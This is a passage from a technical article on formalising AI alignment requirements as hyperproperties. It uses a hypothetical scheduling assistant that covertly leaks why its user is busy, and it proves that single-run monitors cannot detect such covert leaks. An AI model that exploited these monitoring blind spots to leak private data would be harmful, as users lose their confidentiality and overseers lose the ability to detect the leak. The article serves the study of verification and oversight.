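# AI alignment requirements as hyperproperties over distributions of execution traces

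## Traces, properties of traces, and properties of whole systems

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. To verify an alignment requirement, someone must first state it precisely enough that a system either meets it or fails it. Some requirements can be tested on one run at a time. If an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) must never delete a file without its user's approval, the record of a single run shows whether it did so in that run. Other requirements compare runs. An assistant that keeps a secret behaves the same way whatever the secret is, and a consistent system acts the same under test as in real use. A single run's record is not enough to check either requirement. Computer scientists call requirements on all of a system's runs taken together hyperproperties, and they developed most of the theory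 for computer security, well before language models.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that is asked to find a time for a team meeting. The user authorises it to share when they are free or busy, but it must not let anyone learn why they are busy. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not from the paper, that slots 10 and 11 are free and another slot is taken by either an ordinary meeting or a confidential interview, with equal probability. The assistant offers slot 10 with probability 0.9 if the reason is an ordinary meeting and 0.6 if it is an interview. Otherwise it offers slot 11. Each message on its own shares only what the user authorised, namely that a slot is free. But an offer of slot 11 is four times as likely when there is an interview, so a colleague who receives that offer learns something about why the user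 is busy.

### Traces and trace properties

A trace is the full record of one run of a system: its inputs, outputs, tool calls and internal states, in order. A language-model agent's run starts from a prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and the user's request. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the surrounding software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the cycle. When the tokens spell out a tool call, such as a request to read the calendar, the software runs the tool, appends the result, and returns the longer text to the model. The run ends when the model produces a final answer. *PACE* (2026), a paper on securing such agents, describes an agent as a model with fixed weights that alternates between free text and tool calls, with each context giving rise to a probability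 distribution over whole runs.

The scheduling assistant's trace would contain the request, the calendar call, the calendar's contents (including the hidden reason) and the offer. If we consider only the reason and the slot, the assistant has four traces: meeting and slot 10, meeting and slot 11, interview and slot 10, and interview and slot 11.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the definitions that most later work uses. A trace t is a sequence of states t[0], t[1], t[2] and so on, where a state can hold whatever the analyst needs. All traces are infinite because a run that stops is treated as repeating its last state forever, a convention already present in *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985). A system is a non-empty set T containing the traces of all the runs it can produce. For the assistant, T has the four members just listed. The set records which runs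 are possible but not their probabilities, which matter below.

A trace property is also a set of traces, the acceptable ones. A system T satisfies a trace property P when every trace of T lies in P, that is, when T ⊆ P. Clarkson and Schneider's first example is the policy that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file:

NRW = { t : there are no positions i < j such that t[i] is a file read and t[j] is a network write }

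A monitor needs only the current run to check this policy. If that run contains a forbidden sequence, the system violates the policy, regardless of what happens in other runs. Access control, which requires every operation to match the requester's rights, is also a trace property.

A rule like NRW would stop the assistant from leaking the user's calendar, but it would also stop the assistant from working, because its job is to read the calendar and then send somebody a message. The user wants a weaker requirement that is harder to state: the message may depend on some of the calendar's contents but not on the rest.

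### Hyperproperties

A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. Since a system is a set of traces, a hyperproperty is in effect the set of systems that a policy allows. A system T satisfies a hyperproperty H when T ∈ H, whereas it satisfies a trace property P when T ⊆ P.

Every trace property has an equivalent hyperproperty, which Clarkson and Schneider call its lift. A system satisfies P exactly when it is a subset of P, so the list of allowed systems is the set of all subsets of P:

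[P] = { T : T ⊆ P }

Suppose that only two traces are acceptable, a and b. The lift then allows the systems {a}, {b} and {a, b} (along with the empty set, which does not count as a system). The policy "the system always does the same thing, either a or b" allows {a} and {b} but forbids {a, b}. No trace property expresses this policy, because a trace property that allows both {a} and {b} accepts both traces and must therefore also allow {a, b}.

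Secrecy policies have this form. The oldest precise one is noninterference, which requires that protected inputs not affect what an observer sees. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines it for groups of users sharing a computer. One group does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. Formally, for every sequence of commands, the second group must receive exactly the same output when the first group's commands are removed and the machine is rerun from the start.

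Goguen and Meseguer's machine is deterministic, so the same commands always give the same output. An agent that samples its tokens can respond to the same input in several ways, and so can a program whose parts run in parallel. Security researchers therefore had to decide what noninterference should mean for such systems. Two of their definitions are useful here. Both label protected information "high" and information an outside observer may see "low".

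Observational determinism is the strict answer. Zdancewic and Myers (2003), in *Observational Determinism for Concurrent Program Security*, adopted it for parallel programs, following earlier proposals by John McLean and A. W. Roscoe. With ≈ for "looks the same to the low observer", it reads:

OD = { T : for all t, t′ ∈ T, if t[0] ≈ t′[0] then t ≈ t′ }

Any two runs that look alike to the observer at the start must look alike throughout. The system may still make random choices internally, provided that they don't affect what the observer sees.

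Generalised noninterference tolerates visible randomness. Write high(t) for the protected inputs in a trace and low(t) for the events that the observer sees:

GNI = { T : for all t₁, t₂ ∈ T there is a t₃ ∈ T with high(t₃) = high(t₁) and low(t₃) = low(t₂) }

For any two runs of the system, there must be a third that combines the secret from the first with the visible behaviour from the second. Every visible behaviour is then possible under every secret, so an observer cannot rule out any secret from the behaviour they see.

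Neither OD nor GNI is a trace property. A system with a single trace satisfies both, because a trace looks the same as itself and, in GNI, the one trace can fill all three roles. If OD were the lift of some trace property P, then P would have to contain every trace, since each one is acceptable on its own. Every system would then satisfy OD, but some do not. The same argument applies to GNI. Examining one run more closely does not help, because whether a trace is acceptable depends on which other traces the system has.

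The scheduling assistant fails observational determinism because two runs with the same free and busy slots can end in different offers. An assistant that tossed a coin between slots 10 and 11, regardless of the reason, would also fail, even though it leaks nothing. Pandey and colleagues make the same objection to a similar condition on sets of runs. The scheduling assistant passes generalised noninterference because all four combinations of reason and slot can occur. It still leaks information about the reason, but only through the difference between the probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, which a set of possible traces does not record. Clarkson and Schneider also define a probabilistic noninterference, which compares how likely the observations are and is also a hyperproperty.

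Secrecy is not the only source of examples. Service contracts often promise an average response time, and Clarkson and Schneider show that the promise can mean two things. "The mean response time in each run is under one second" is a trace property. "The mean response time over all runs is at most one second" is a hyperproperty:

RT = { T : the mean of all response times occurring in traces of T is at most 1 second }

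Suppose the runs of a system have response times of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 3 seconds. The mean is 0.88 seconds and the system passes. If the four quick runs are removed, the system fails, even though its one remaining run was also a run of the original system. Whether a slow run is acceptable therefore depends on the system's other runs. A weakness of the formula is that it averages a set of numbers, so it counts each distinct response time once, however often it occurs. A slow response that happens once in a million runs weighs as much as one that happens in every other run. Here too, the set of traces leaves out something the engineer cares about, in this case how often each response time occurs.

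Finkbeiner (2023), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, gives error-resistant codes as another example of a hyperproperty. The outputs for any two different inputs must differ in at least a fixed number of positions, so that a noisy channel cannot turn one into the other. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) treats an agent's knowledge as a hyperproperty too. An agent knows a fact on one run if the fact holds on every run that the agent cannot tell apart from it.

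### Bad things, good things and the size of a counterexample

How one verifies a requirement depends on what a violation looks like. Alpern and Schneider drew the standard distinction between safety and liveness for trace properties. A safety property rules out some "bad thing", and if a run violates the property, there is an identifiable moment at which the bad thing has happened and no continuation can undo it. NRW is a safety property because once the network write has followed the file read, nothing later in the run can undo the violation. A liveness property requires some "good thing", which can still happen later however the run has gone so far. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, so a tester who has waited an hour for an answer has not refuted it.

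Many trace properties combine safety and liveness. For example, a program is totally correct if it never stops with a wrong result (safety) and eventually stops (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property splits into a safety part and a liveness part, so that a run is acceptable exactly when it meets both. The split matters in practice because the two parts need different proofs. To prove safety, one finds an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove liveness, one shows that some quantity keeps shrinking and cannot shrink forever.

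Clarkson and Schneider extended the distinction between safety and liveness from trace properties to hyperproperties. A system violates a safety hyperproperty, or hypersafety, when it produces a finite set of finite traces that violates the requirement no matter how the traces are extended or how many more are added. For a liveness hyperproperty, any finite set of finite traces can be extended to a system that satisfies the requirement. Every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty.

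Observational determinism is hypersafety, because a tester can refute it with one pair of runs that began alike for the observer and then visibly diverged. Generalised noninterference is a liveness hyperproperty, so nobody can refute it from a finite collection of runs without some other knowledge of what the system cannot do. Suppose a tester has recorded a thousand runs of an assistant, and an interview never coincided with slot 11. The next run may supply the missing combination. *Hyper Separation Logic (extended version)* (2026) observes that expressing a violation requires saying that certain runs exist and that all runs have some further feature. A finite record cannot establish that second claim. Mean response time is also a liveness hyperproperty, since enough quick runs can always bring the average down.

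A hypersafety property is k-safety if every violation can be shown by a set of at most k finite traces. Lifted safety properties are exactly the case k = 1, and observational determinism is 2-safety. For larger k, Clarkson and Schneider use the example of a system that splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. The system must not output all k shares across its runs. Each run might reveal only one share, so showing a violation can require k runs. If the policy covers secret-sharing schemes of every size, it is still hypersafety, but it is not k-safety for any fixed k.

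### Self-composition

Verification software mostly checks trace properties. The modelling language Alloy is typical. According to *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025), it could only test whether a property held in each trace separately, until the paper extended it to quantify over traces. Existing tools can check k-safety without modification if k copies of the system, running side by side, are treated as one larger system. A comparison between k runs of the original system is then a property of a single run of the larger one. This method is called self-composition, a name that comes from *Secure information flow by self-composition* (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2011).

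As an example, the construction can be applied to the program P, "l := h", which copies a secret variable h into a public variable l. Appending a copy of P with every variable renamed gives the longer program "l := h; l′ := h′". The leak can then be found by checking an ordinary property of this program, namely that if l = l′ at the start, then l = l′ at the end, whatever h and h′ were. The check fails because with h = 0 and h′ = 1, the program ends with l = 0 and l′ = 1.

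The scheduling assistant works the same way. Two copies receive the same free and busy slots, their hidden reasons vary freely, and the copies must never offer different slots. The four traces give sixteen ordered pairs, and the offered slots differ in eight of them, so the combined system breaks the requirement. In four of those eight pairs, both copies have the same reason (an ordinary meeting in two pairs, an interview in the other two), so the difference comes from randomness and not from the secret. Observational determinism is again harsh, because it forbids these differences too.

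Clarkson and Schneider proved that for every system S and every k-safety hyperproperty, there is an ordinary safety property that the k-fold combination of S satisfies exactly when S satisfies the hyperproperty. Invariance arguments can therefore be used to verify every k-safety hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider found no comparably complete method for other hypersafety properties or for liveness hyperproperties.

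Self-composition can make the system to be checked much larger. If a system has a thousand states, two copies have up to a million combined states and three copies up to a billion. Terauchi and Aiken, who introduced the term 2-safety in *Secure Information Flow as a Safety Problem* (2005), ran into trouble when they applied self-composition in practice, and made more progress by combining it with type systems, which classify a program's variables as secret or public before it runs. Finkbeiner describes self-composition as a method for requirements that use only "for all runs" or only "there is a run", which include observational determinism. The method does not work unmodified for generalised noninterference, which switches from "for all" to "there is". Other algorithms exist for finite systems, but each further switch between "for all" and "there is" adds an exponential to the computational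 complexity.

### Narrowing a design

Programmers often begin with a loose specification that permits many behaviours and tighten it step by step until a computer can execute it. This is called refinement. In its simplest form, one system refines another when its set of traces is a subset of the other's. This kind of refinement preserves trace properties, because if every trace of the original system is acceptable, so is every trace in the subset.

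A system that satisfies a hyperproperty may stop satisfying it when the system is refined, meaning that its set of possible behaviors is narrowed. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system outputs 0, 1, or the value of a secret bit h, choosing freely among the three. Both 0 and 1 are possible outputs whatever the value of h, so the set of possible outputs does not depend on the secret. A refinement that always outputs h adds no new behavior, but it reveals the secret every time.

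Narrowing a system preserves hypersafety. If the narrower system broke a safety hyperproperty, it would contain a finite set of partial runs that violates the property whatever behaviour is added. The wider system contains the same partial runs, so it would already have been in violation. Narrowing can break generalised noninterference, because that property requires certain runs to exist and narrowing can remove them. It can also break a requirement on mean response time, as it did above when the four quick runs were removed.

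Zdancewic and Myers took the danger seriously because an attacker can exploit it even if no programmer narrows the program's possible behaviors. They consider three commands running in parallel: "l := true", "l := false" and "l := h". Whatever h is, l can end up true or false. But the thread scheduler decides which command runs next, and if it tends to run the third command last, l usually ends up equal to h. Even if every order is equally likely, l equals h two times in three, because the last write determines l and two of the three possible last writes agree with h. They therefore preferred observational determinism, despite its strictness.

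Developers narrow a language-model agent's behaviour whenever they lower its sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses tokens. At temperature zero, it always takes the most probable token. If the scheduling assistant chooses the slot with a single token, it then offers slot 10 in every run, because that slot's probability is above one half for both ordinary meetings (0.9) and interviews (0.6). This removes the leak. If the probability for interviews were 0.4 instead, the assistant would offer slot 10 for every ordinary meeting and slot 11 for every interview, turning a partial leak into a complete one.

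## From sets of traces to probability distributions

At any temperature above zero, a language model can in principle produce any text in any context. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the mechanism. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoder (the software that picks the next token) turns the scores into probabilities. Each token's probability is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of these terms over the whole vocabulary. Since e to any power is positive, every token has a positive probability. The probability of a longer text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) note in *The Truncation Blind Spot* that temperature rescales these probabilities but does not by itself rule out any token. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count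 about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible texts of 20 tokens.

### Why possible outputs are not enough

If every text is possible in every context, neither set-based definition of secrecy separates safe models from leaky ones. Generalised noninterference depends only on which traces are possible, not on how likely they are. It therefore holds even for an assistant that names the confidential interview in 99 runs out of 100, because that assistant has a very small chance of writing the same message about an ordinary meeting. Every assistant that samples its visible text fails observational determinism, like the coin-tossing assistant earlier, even if it leaks nothing.

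This argument covers only the text the model generates. The surrounding software can follow fixed rules that make some outputs impossible. If a filter blocked messages based on the hidden reason, the set of possible messages could differ between an ordinary meeting and an interview.

For agents that sample, Pandey and colleagues therefore require statistical independence instead of comparing sets. Once we fix what the user has authorised, the distribution of the agent's disclosures must not vary with the rest of the private context, a condition that allows harmless coin tosses.

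A decoder draws its tokens with a pseudo-random number generator. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the output becomes a fixed function once the generator's state, the model's weights, the context, the decoding procedure and the numerical environment are all fixed, and an engineer can use this to replay a run. But the colleague who receives an offer neither chooses nor sees the generator's state, so what the colleague can learn still depends on the distribution.

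### Greedy decoding and truncated sampling

Temperature zero normally means greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Each context then has a single output, so comparing sets gives the same answer as comparing distributions. Under either comparison, the agent keeps the secret exactly when its output is the same whatever the secret is.

In practice, the output of greedy decoding can depend on how many requests the server processes together in a batch, as well as on the context. Computers round as they add, so the order of additions affects the last digits of a sum, and the batch size can change that order. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), these tiny differences can change which token scores highest when the top two scores are close. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) demonstrates the effect with one prompt to Qwen3-8B, a small open model.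 In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output departed from the stand-alone output at token 58, while three other batches matched the stand-alone output exactly. A test of one prompt can't establish how common the effect is.

For verification, the batch is an extra input. If nobody records it, even an agent that uses greedy decoding has a distribution over outputs. Engineers can remove this source of variation, though this usually reduces speed, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact reproducibility is a tractable engineering problem.

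Many systems discard unlikely tokens and sample from the rest, a compromise between greedy decoding and full sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The discarded tokens are often reasonable. In an example from *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), the older model GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name", so top-p sampling with p = 0.95 rules out "was". Garcés Arias and colleagues found that, averaged over five open models, about 18% of the tokens chosen by human writers fell outside the permitted group at k = 10, and about 8% did at either k = 50 or p = 0.9.

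Under truncation, different contexts can permit different outputs, so generalised noninterference is no longer trivially true. Suppose the scheduling assistant chooses its slot with a single token and uses top-p sampling with p = 0.8. For an ordinary meeting, slot 10 already has probability 0.9, so the decoder discards slot 11. For an interview, slot 10 has only 0.6, so the decoder keeps both slots. Truncation therefore makes the leak worse, because an observer who sees slot 11 offered can now be certain that there is an interview, whereas under full sampling the offer was only evidence of one.

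### Three kinds of requirement

Let μ_c be the probability distribution over traces that an agent produces in context c. The context includes everything settled before the run starts, such as the prompt and the calendar. Requirements on agents that behave randomly can then take three forms.

| Kind of requirement | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trace property with probability 1 | μ_c(P) = 1 for every context c | The agent never deletes a file without approval |
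| Probability bound on one distribution | μ(H) ≤ 0.001, where H is the set of harmful traces | The agent produces harmful output in at most one run in 1,000 |
| Relation between distributions | μ_c and μ_c′ agree, exactly or nearly, on what matters | The agent acts the same in a safety test as in real use |

One run can show that a system violates the rule about deleting files. If the agent deletes a file without approval, that run had a positive probability, so the probability of compliance is below 1. The same reasoning applies to any safety property, since a finite part of a run is enough to show a violation. A model that samples without truncation cannot satisfy such a rule on its own, because the tokens that spell out the forbidden tool call always have positive probability, so the surrounding software has to block the call.

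The bound of one in 1,000 allows some harm, so a single harmful output does not show that an agent violates it. An agent exactly at the limit has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful output in 1,000 independent runs, while an agent with twice the permitted rate has about a 14% chance of producing none. More runs reduce the chance of a wrong conclusion but never eliminate it, and statistical testing determines how many are needed.

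A bound must also specify which runs it covers. Suppose 5% of an agent's runs involve questions about medication, and the agent causes harm in one in 100 of those runs and in none of the others. Its overall rate of harm is one in 2,000, which meets the limit of one in 1,000, but its rate for medication questions is ten times that limit.

A requirement on an average is also a requirement on one distribution. In the earlier example of four quick responses (0.2 to 0.5 seconds) and a slow one (3 seconds), the mean depends on how likely each response is. If the four quick ones are equally likely, the mean is about 0.35 seconds when the slow one happens once in a million runs. When the slow one happens in half of all runs, the mean is about 1.7 seconds and the system fails its one-second target.

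A relation between distributions is harder to test, because each run comes from one context and does not show what the agent would have done in another. An assistant that ignores the hidden reason, and offers slot 10 with probability 0.75 whatever the reason is, could offer slot 11 in a given run, and so could the leaking assistant. A pair of runs is not enough to tell them apart either. If an ordinary meeting leads to slot 10 and an interview to slot 11, the pair violates observational determinism, but the assistant that ignores the reason produces such a pair 19% of the time, compared with 36% for the leaking one.

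A long record of offers does not help either if it leaves out the reasons. Meetings and interviews are equally likely, so the leaking assistant offers slot 10 with overall probability ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.75, exactly like the other assistant. The difference appears only when each offer is matched with its reason:

| Reason and offer | Leaking assistant | Assistant that ignores the reason |
|---|---|---|
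| Meeting, slot 10 | 0.45 | 0.375 |
| Meeting, slot 11 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Interview, slot 10 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Interview, slot 11 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| Slot 10 overall | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Matching offers with reasons can still mislead if the contexts differ in other ways. If interviews tend to fall on days when slot 10 is busy, an assistant that ignores the reason will offer slot 11 more often when there is an interview. The comparison must hold constant everything the assistant is allowed to use.

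### Probabilistic noninterference

Security researchers formalized this comparison long before language models. James W. Gray III introduced probabilistic noninterference in 1991, and Gray (1992) presents a general model of random computer systems with a security definition based on Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference. *A Logical Approach to Multilevel Security of Probabilistic Systems* (Gray and Syverson, 1998) reports that Randy Browne had independently reached an equivalent definition in an unpublished 1989 manuscript. The motive was that a system could satisfy several existing definitions and still let a program with access to secrets send signals by changing the probabilities of what others saw.

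In the notation used here, an agent satisfies probabilistic noninterference if

μ_c(E) = μ_c′(E)

for every pair of contexts c and c′ that differ only in protected inputs, and for every event E that the observer can recognise. "The offer is slot 11" is such an event. So is "the third message arrives late", if the observer has a clock.

Users and attackers also make choices that an analyst may not want to assign probabilities to. Gray and Syverson treat all such choices as a strategy selected before the run starts, so the only randomness left is the system's own and any in the strategy. What the observer sees must then have the same probabilities under any two strategies that differ only on the secret side. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the observer knows the probability of each output before it arrives. If the scheduling assistant uses the hidden reason, a colleague who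 knows how the assistant works does not know whether slot 11 has probability 0.1 or 0.4. If the assistant ignores the reason, the colleague knows that the probability is 0.25.

Some systems meet the exact definition. A perfectly secure cipher, for example, produces each ciphertext with the same probability whatever the message, a condition that Clarkson and Schneider also express as a hyperproperty. Most large systems do not meet the definition, and Gray and Syverson considered real secure systems too complex to be completely free of covert channels. A language model is even less likely to meet it, because changing one word of its context usually changes its token probabilities at least slightly.

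### Approximate noninterference

A practical requirement has to permit small differences, so it needs a way to measure them. Di Pierro, Hankin and Wiklicky, in *Approximate Non-Interference*, compare the probabilities of each final result and take the largest gap. One of their examples is a program that copies a secret bit to a public variable half the time and writes a random bit otherwise. Both public values are always possible, but the value 1 has probability ¾ if the secret is 1 and ¼ if it is 0, a gap of ½. In another example, two cash machines accept different PINs out of 10,000. An intruder who tries one PIN at random sees a gap of only 1/10,000, which the designers might reasonably accept.

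The largest gap in probability for any single result is a poor measure for language models because they spread their probability over a vast number of texts. Suppose a model picks uniformly from a million messages when there is an interview and from a million entirely different messages when there is not. The probability of each message differs by only one in a million between the two cases, but every message reveals whether there is an interview.

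Total variation distance avoids this problem by taking the largest gap for any event, including events that group many outputs together:

TV(μ, ν) = max over events E of |μ(E) − ν(E)| = ½ × the sum over outputs y of |μ(y) − ν(y)|

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no output in common, as with the two million messages. For the scheduling assistant, it is ½ × (|0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4|) = 0.3. When there are only two possible outputs, as here, it equals the gap that Di Pierro and colleagues use. An agent satisfies approximate noninterference with tolerance δ if the distance is at most δ for every pair of contexts that differ only in protected inputs.

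The total variation distance is also the lowest rate at which paired runs can disagree. Suppose the assistant draws a random number u between 0 and 1, and offers slot 10 if u is below 0.9 for an ordinary meeting or below 0.6 for an interview. If two runs share the same u, their offers differ only when u lies between 0.6 and 0.9, which happens 30% of the time, the minimum possible. Other pairings can disagree more often. Suppose instead that the assistant offers slot 10 when u is below 0.75 for a meeting and when u is at least 0.25 for an interview. Each offer has the same probability in both cases, so it leaks nothing about the type of meeting to someone who cannot see u. Yet runs with the same u disagree half the time, so a tester who replays runs with the same random seed could report a leak that does not exist.

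A leak can be serious even when the total variation distance is small, if the revealing output is rare. Suppose an assistant mentions the interview once in 1,000 runs when there is one, and once in a billion runs when there is not. The distance is only about 0.001, but the message is a million times as likely when there is an interview, so anyone who receives it has very strong evidence of one.

Differential privacy limits such ratios. Statisticians use it to publish results about a group of people without revealing much about any one of them. It requires that for any two databases that differ in one person's data, and for every event E,

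μ(E) ≤ e^ε × ν(E) and ν(E) ≤ e^ε × μ(E)

where μ and ν are the distributions of published results and ε sets the strictness. This is a relational requirement, because it compares what the same procedure would do with different inputs. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018), in *HyperPCTL*, include it among the requirements that their logic for comparing probabilities can express.

The same bound can be applied to the scheduling assistant by replacing the two databases with two calendars that differ only in the hidden reason. Slot 10 is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as likely for a meeting as for an interview, and slot 11 is 0.4/0.1 = 4 times as likely for an interview as for a meeting. The largest ratio is 4, so the smallest ε that satisfies the bound is ln 4, or about 1.39.

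A common relaxation combines the two measures by adding an allowance δ to the right-hand side of each inequality. If the permitted ratio e^ε is 1, the condition is equivalent to a total variation distance of at most δ, so the assistant satisfies it only if δ is at least 0.3. With a permitted ratio of 2, δ must be at least 0.2, and with a ratio of 4 no allowance is needed. A ratio bound suits a secret that must not come out even once, while total variation distance suits cases where a rare difference in behaviour does little damage.

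The measures also show how much the decoding method matters, again assuming that a single token determines the slot:

| Decoding method | P(slot 10), meeting | P(slot 10), interview | Total variation distance | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sampling | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 |
| Top-p with p = 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | unbounded |
| Greedy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

### Hyperproperties, or a class of their own

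A set of traces seems to leave no room for probabilities, but Clarkson and Schneider make room by writing them into the states. In a probabilistic system, a function p(s, s′) gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′. Each state in a trace can carry the probability of the step that follows it. The scheduling assistant's four traces then become:

- (meeting, 0.9) → slot 10
- (meeting, 0.1) → slot 11
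- (interview, 0.6) → slot 10
- (interview, 0.4) → slot 11

The probability of a finite trace is the product of its labels, and the probability of an observation is the sum of the probabilities of all traces that look the same to the observer. Probabilistic noninterference is the set of all labelled systems in which these sums do not depend on the secret. Each system is a set of traces, so this set of systems is a hyperproperty. The function p depends only on the current state, but it can still describe a language model, because the state can contain all the text so far.

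Clarkson and Schneider also show that probabilistic noninterference is hypersafety among such systems if they have finitely many states. Finitely many labelled traces then determine the probability of any finite observation, and adding more traces cannot change it. The argument can fail with infinitely many states. An agent with a finite vocabulary and a limit on text length has finitely many text states, so the finite case covers its text generation.

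A tester still cannot refute probabilistic noninterference by watching a few runs, because the counterexample consists of traces with their labels, and a tester who only receives the assistant's offers never sees the labels. A developer with access to the model's token probabilities can read 0.9 and 0.6 directly when one token determines the slot. For longer messages, even the developer cannot add up the probabilities of every text that hints at an interview, because there are far too many such texts.

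On the wide view, every probabilistic requirement is a hyperproperty, and the theory of safety and liveness still applies. This category is so broad that it includes "harmful output in at most one run in 1,000", even though that requirement does not compare contexts. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour use the narrower term "probabilistic hyperproperties" for quantitative relations between independent runs. They treat these as needing their own logic because PCTL, a standard logic for the probabilities of events in one system, cannot relate the probability of an event from one starting state to its probability from another.

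The narrower category is more useful for choosing a verification method. A tool that computes the probability of an event in one system can check the limit on harmful output directly. To check whether the scheduling assistant keeps its secret, the tool must also compare the results from two calendars.

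## No covert leakage: why one run cannot show it

The scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is busy but not why. To make this rule checkable, someone has to specify which parts of the calendar may influence the assistant's messages, and which differences between messages matter. Pandey and colleagues do this with a requirement based on the purpose for which the user shared the data. If two runs agree on their public inputs and on the authorised view (the part of the private context on which disclosures may depend), they must also agree on the policy-relevant part of what they disclose:

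Purpose = { T : for all t, t′ ∈ T, if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)) }

| Function | What it returns | For the scheduling assistant |
|---|---|---|
| low | The public inputs, including the declared purpose | The request to find a time for a team meeting |
| hi | The private context that the agent can read | The full calendar, including the reasons |
| D | The authorised view of that context | Which slots are free and which are busy |
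| obs | What the agent discloses | The message to the colleague |
| α | The policy-relevant part of the disclosure | The slots offered, any reason given, the level of detail and the recipient |

Suppose slots 10 and 11 are free in two runs. In the first, the hidden reason is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In the second, the hidden reason is an interview and the assistant offers slot 11. The runs have the same low and D(hi) but different α(obs), so an assistant that can produce both violates the requirement. If slot 10 were busy in the second run, D(hi) would differ and the requirement would allow a different offer. If the assistant offered slot 10 in both runs but in slightly different words, α would map the two messages to the same value.

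The formula has the same shape as observational determinism, but D and α make it adjustable. D allows some private information to affect the message, and α excludes differences that are irrelevant to the policy. Choosing them is a policy decision, and Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that it can take substantial human judgement in realistic workflows.

### Why no single run breaks the requirement

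Suppose that a per-trace monitor, which sees one run at a time and must decide from it alone, never raises a false alarm. In other words, it never flags a run of a system that meets the requirement. Pandey and colleagues prove that such a monitor detects no violations at all:

1. Take any trace t and imagine a system whose only trace is t. The requirement compares pairs of runs, and the only pair available is t with itself.
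2. The disclosure in t is the same as itself, so this one-run system meets the requirement.
3. The monitor sees only t. It must give the same verdict whether t comes from the one-run system or from a system with many other runs.
4. If the monitor flagged t, it would raise a false alarm on the one-run system. It therefore does not flag t.
5. Since t could be any trace, the monitor never flags anything and misses every violation.

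The proof makes no assumption about how the monitor works. The monitor could be a language model of any ability and could see the whole trace, including the hidden reason.

A monitor can do better if it is designed using prior knowledge of the agent. If an engineer has found that an assistant offers slot 11 only when there is an interview, a monitor can flag that offer. But the engineer could only have learned this by comparing the assistant's behaviour with and without an interview, or by analysing its design.

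The theorem also means that a monitor flagging the word "interview" can raise a false alarm. An assistant that told every colleague "there is a confidential interview", even on days without one, would trigger the monitor but still meet the purpose requirement, because its message does not depend on the reason. Few developers would mind this false alarm, and a separate rule against giving reasons would forbid the message anyway. The theorem's limit on monitors matters for covert leaks, where the revealing message looks exactly like a harmless one.

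The requirement can be trivial. For example, if α treats all disclosures as the same, no two runs can differ under α, so every system complies. Pandey and colleagues prove that the requirement is 2-safety and is not equivalent to any trace property whenever two possible traces share their public inputs and authorised view but differ in their policy-relevant disclosure.

### Agents that behave randomly

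For an agent that samples its tokens, the requirement becomes conditional independence. Write Y for the policy-relevant disclosure α(obs), and H for the private context outside the authorised view. Then for every disclosure y and every value h that H can take:

P(Y = y | low, D(hi), H = h) = P(Y = y | low, D(hi))

This condition means that someone who already knows the request and the free slots learns nothing about the rest of the calendar from the disclosure. The leaking assistant fails because it offers slot 10 with probability 0.9 or 0.6, depending on the reason. The assistant that ignores the reason passes because it always offers slot 10 with probability 0.75.

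One observation is not enough to tell whether an agent meets this condition, because both assistants sometimes offer slot 11. If a monitor raises an alarm when it sees this offer, it is wrong about the assistant that ignores the reason. If it doesn't, it is wrong about the leaking one. Pandey and colleagues prove the general case by constructing, for any single observation, a safe agent and a leaky agent that could both have produced it.

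Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculates how well a monitor can do if it tolerates errors. Xu measures balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violating runs that the monitor blocks and the share of compliant runs that it approves, so that random guessing scores 50%. No monitor that sees one run can score above

½ + ½ × TV(P₀, P₁)

where P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of what the monitor sees from a compliant system and from a violating one. For the two scheduling assistants, the distribution of offers is identical, so the total variation distance is 0 and no monitor beats guessing. If the monitor also sees the hidden reason, the distance rises to 0.15 and the best possible score to 57.5%.

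The bound still allows a monitor to detect careless leaks from a single run. If a system returns a blood type when a customer asks for a delivery address, the leak is visible in that run, and the distance between compliant and violating runs is close to 1. A theorem about all possible systems therefore doesn't imply that single-run monitors are useless against the leaks that occur in practice.

Comparing runs from different calendars overcomes the limit on single runs, but the evidence is statistical because an assistant that ignores the reason could also have produced any finite sample of offers.

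### Requirements that one run can break

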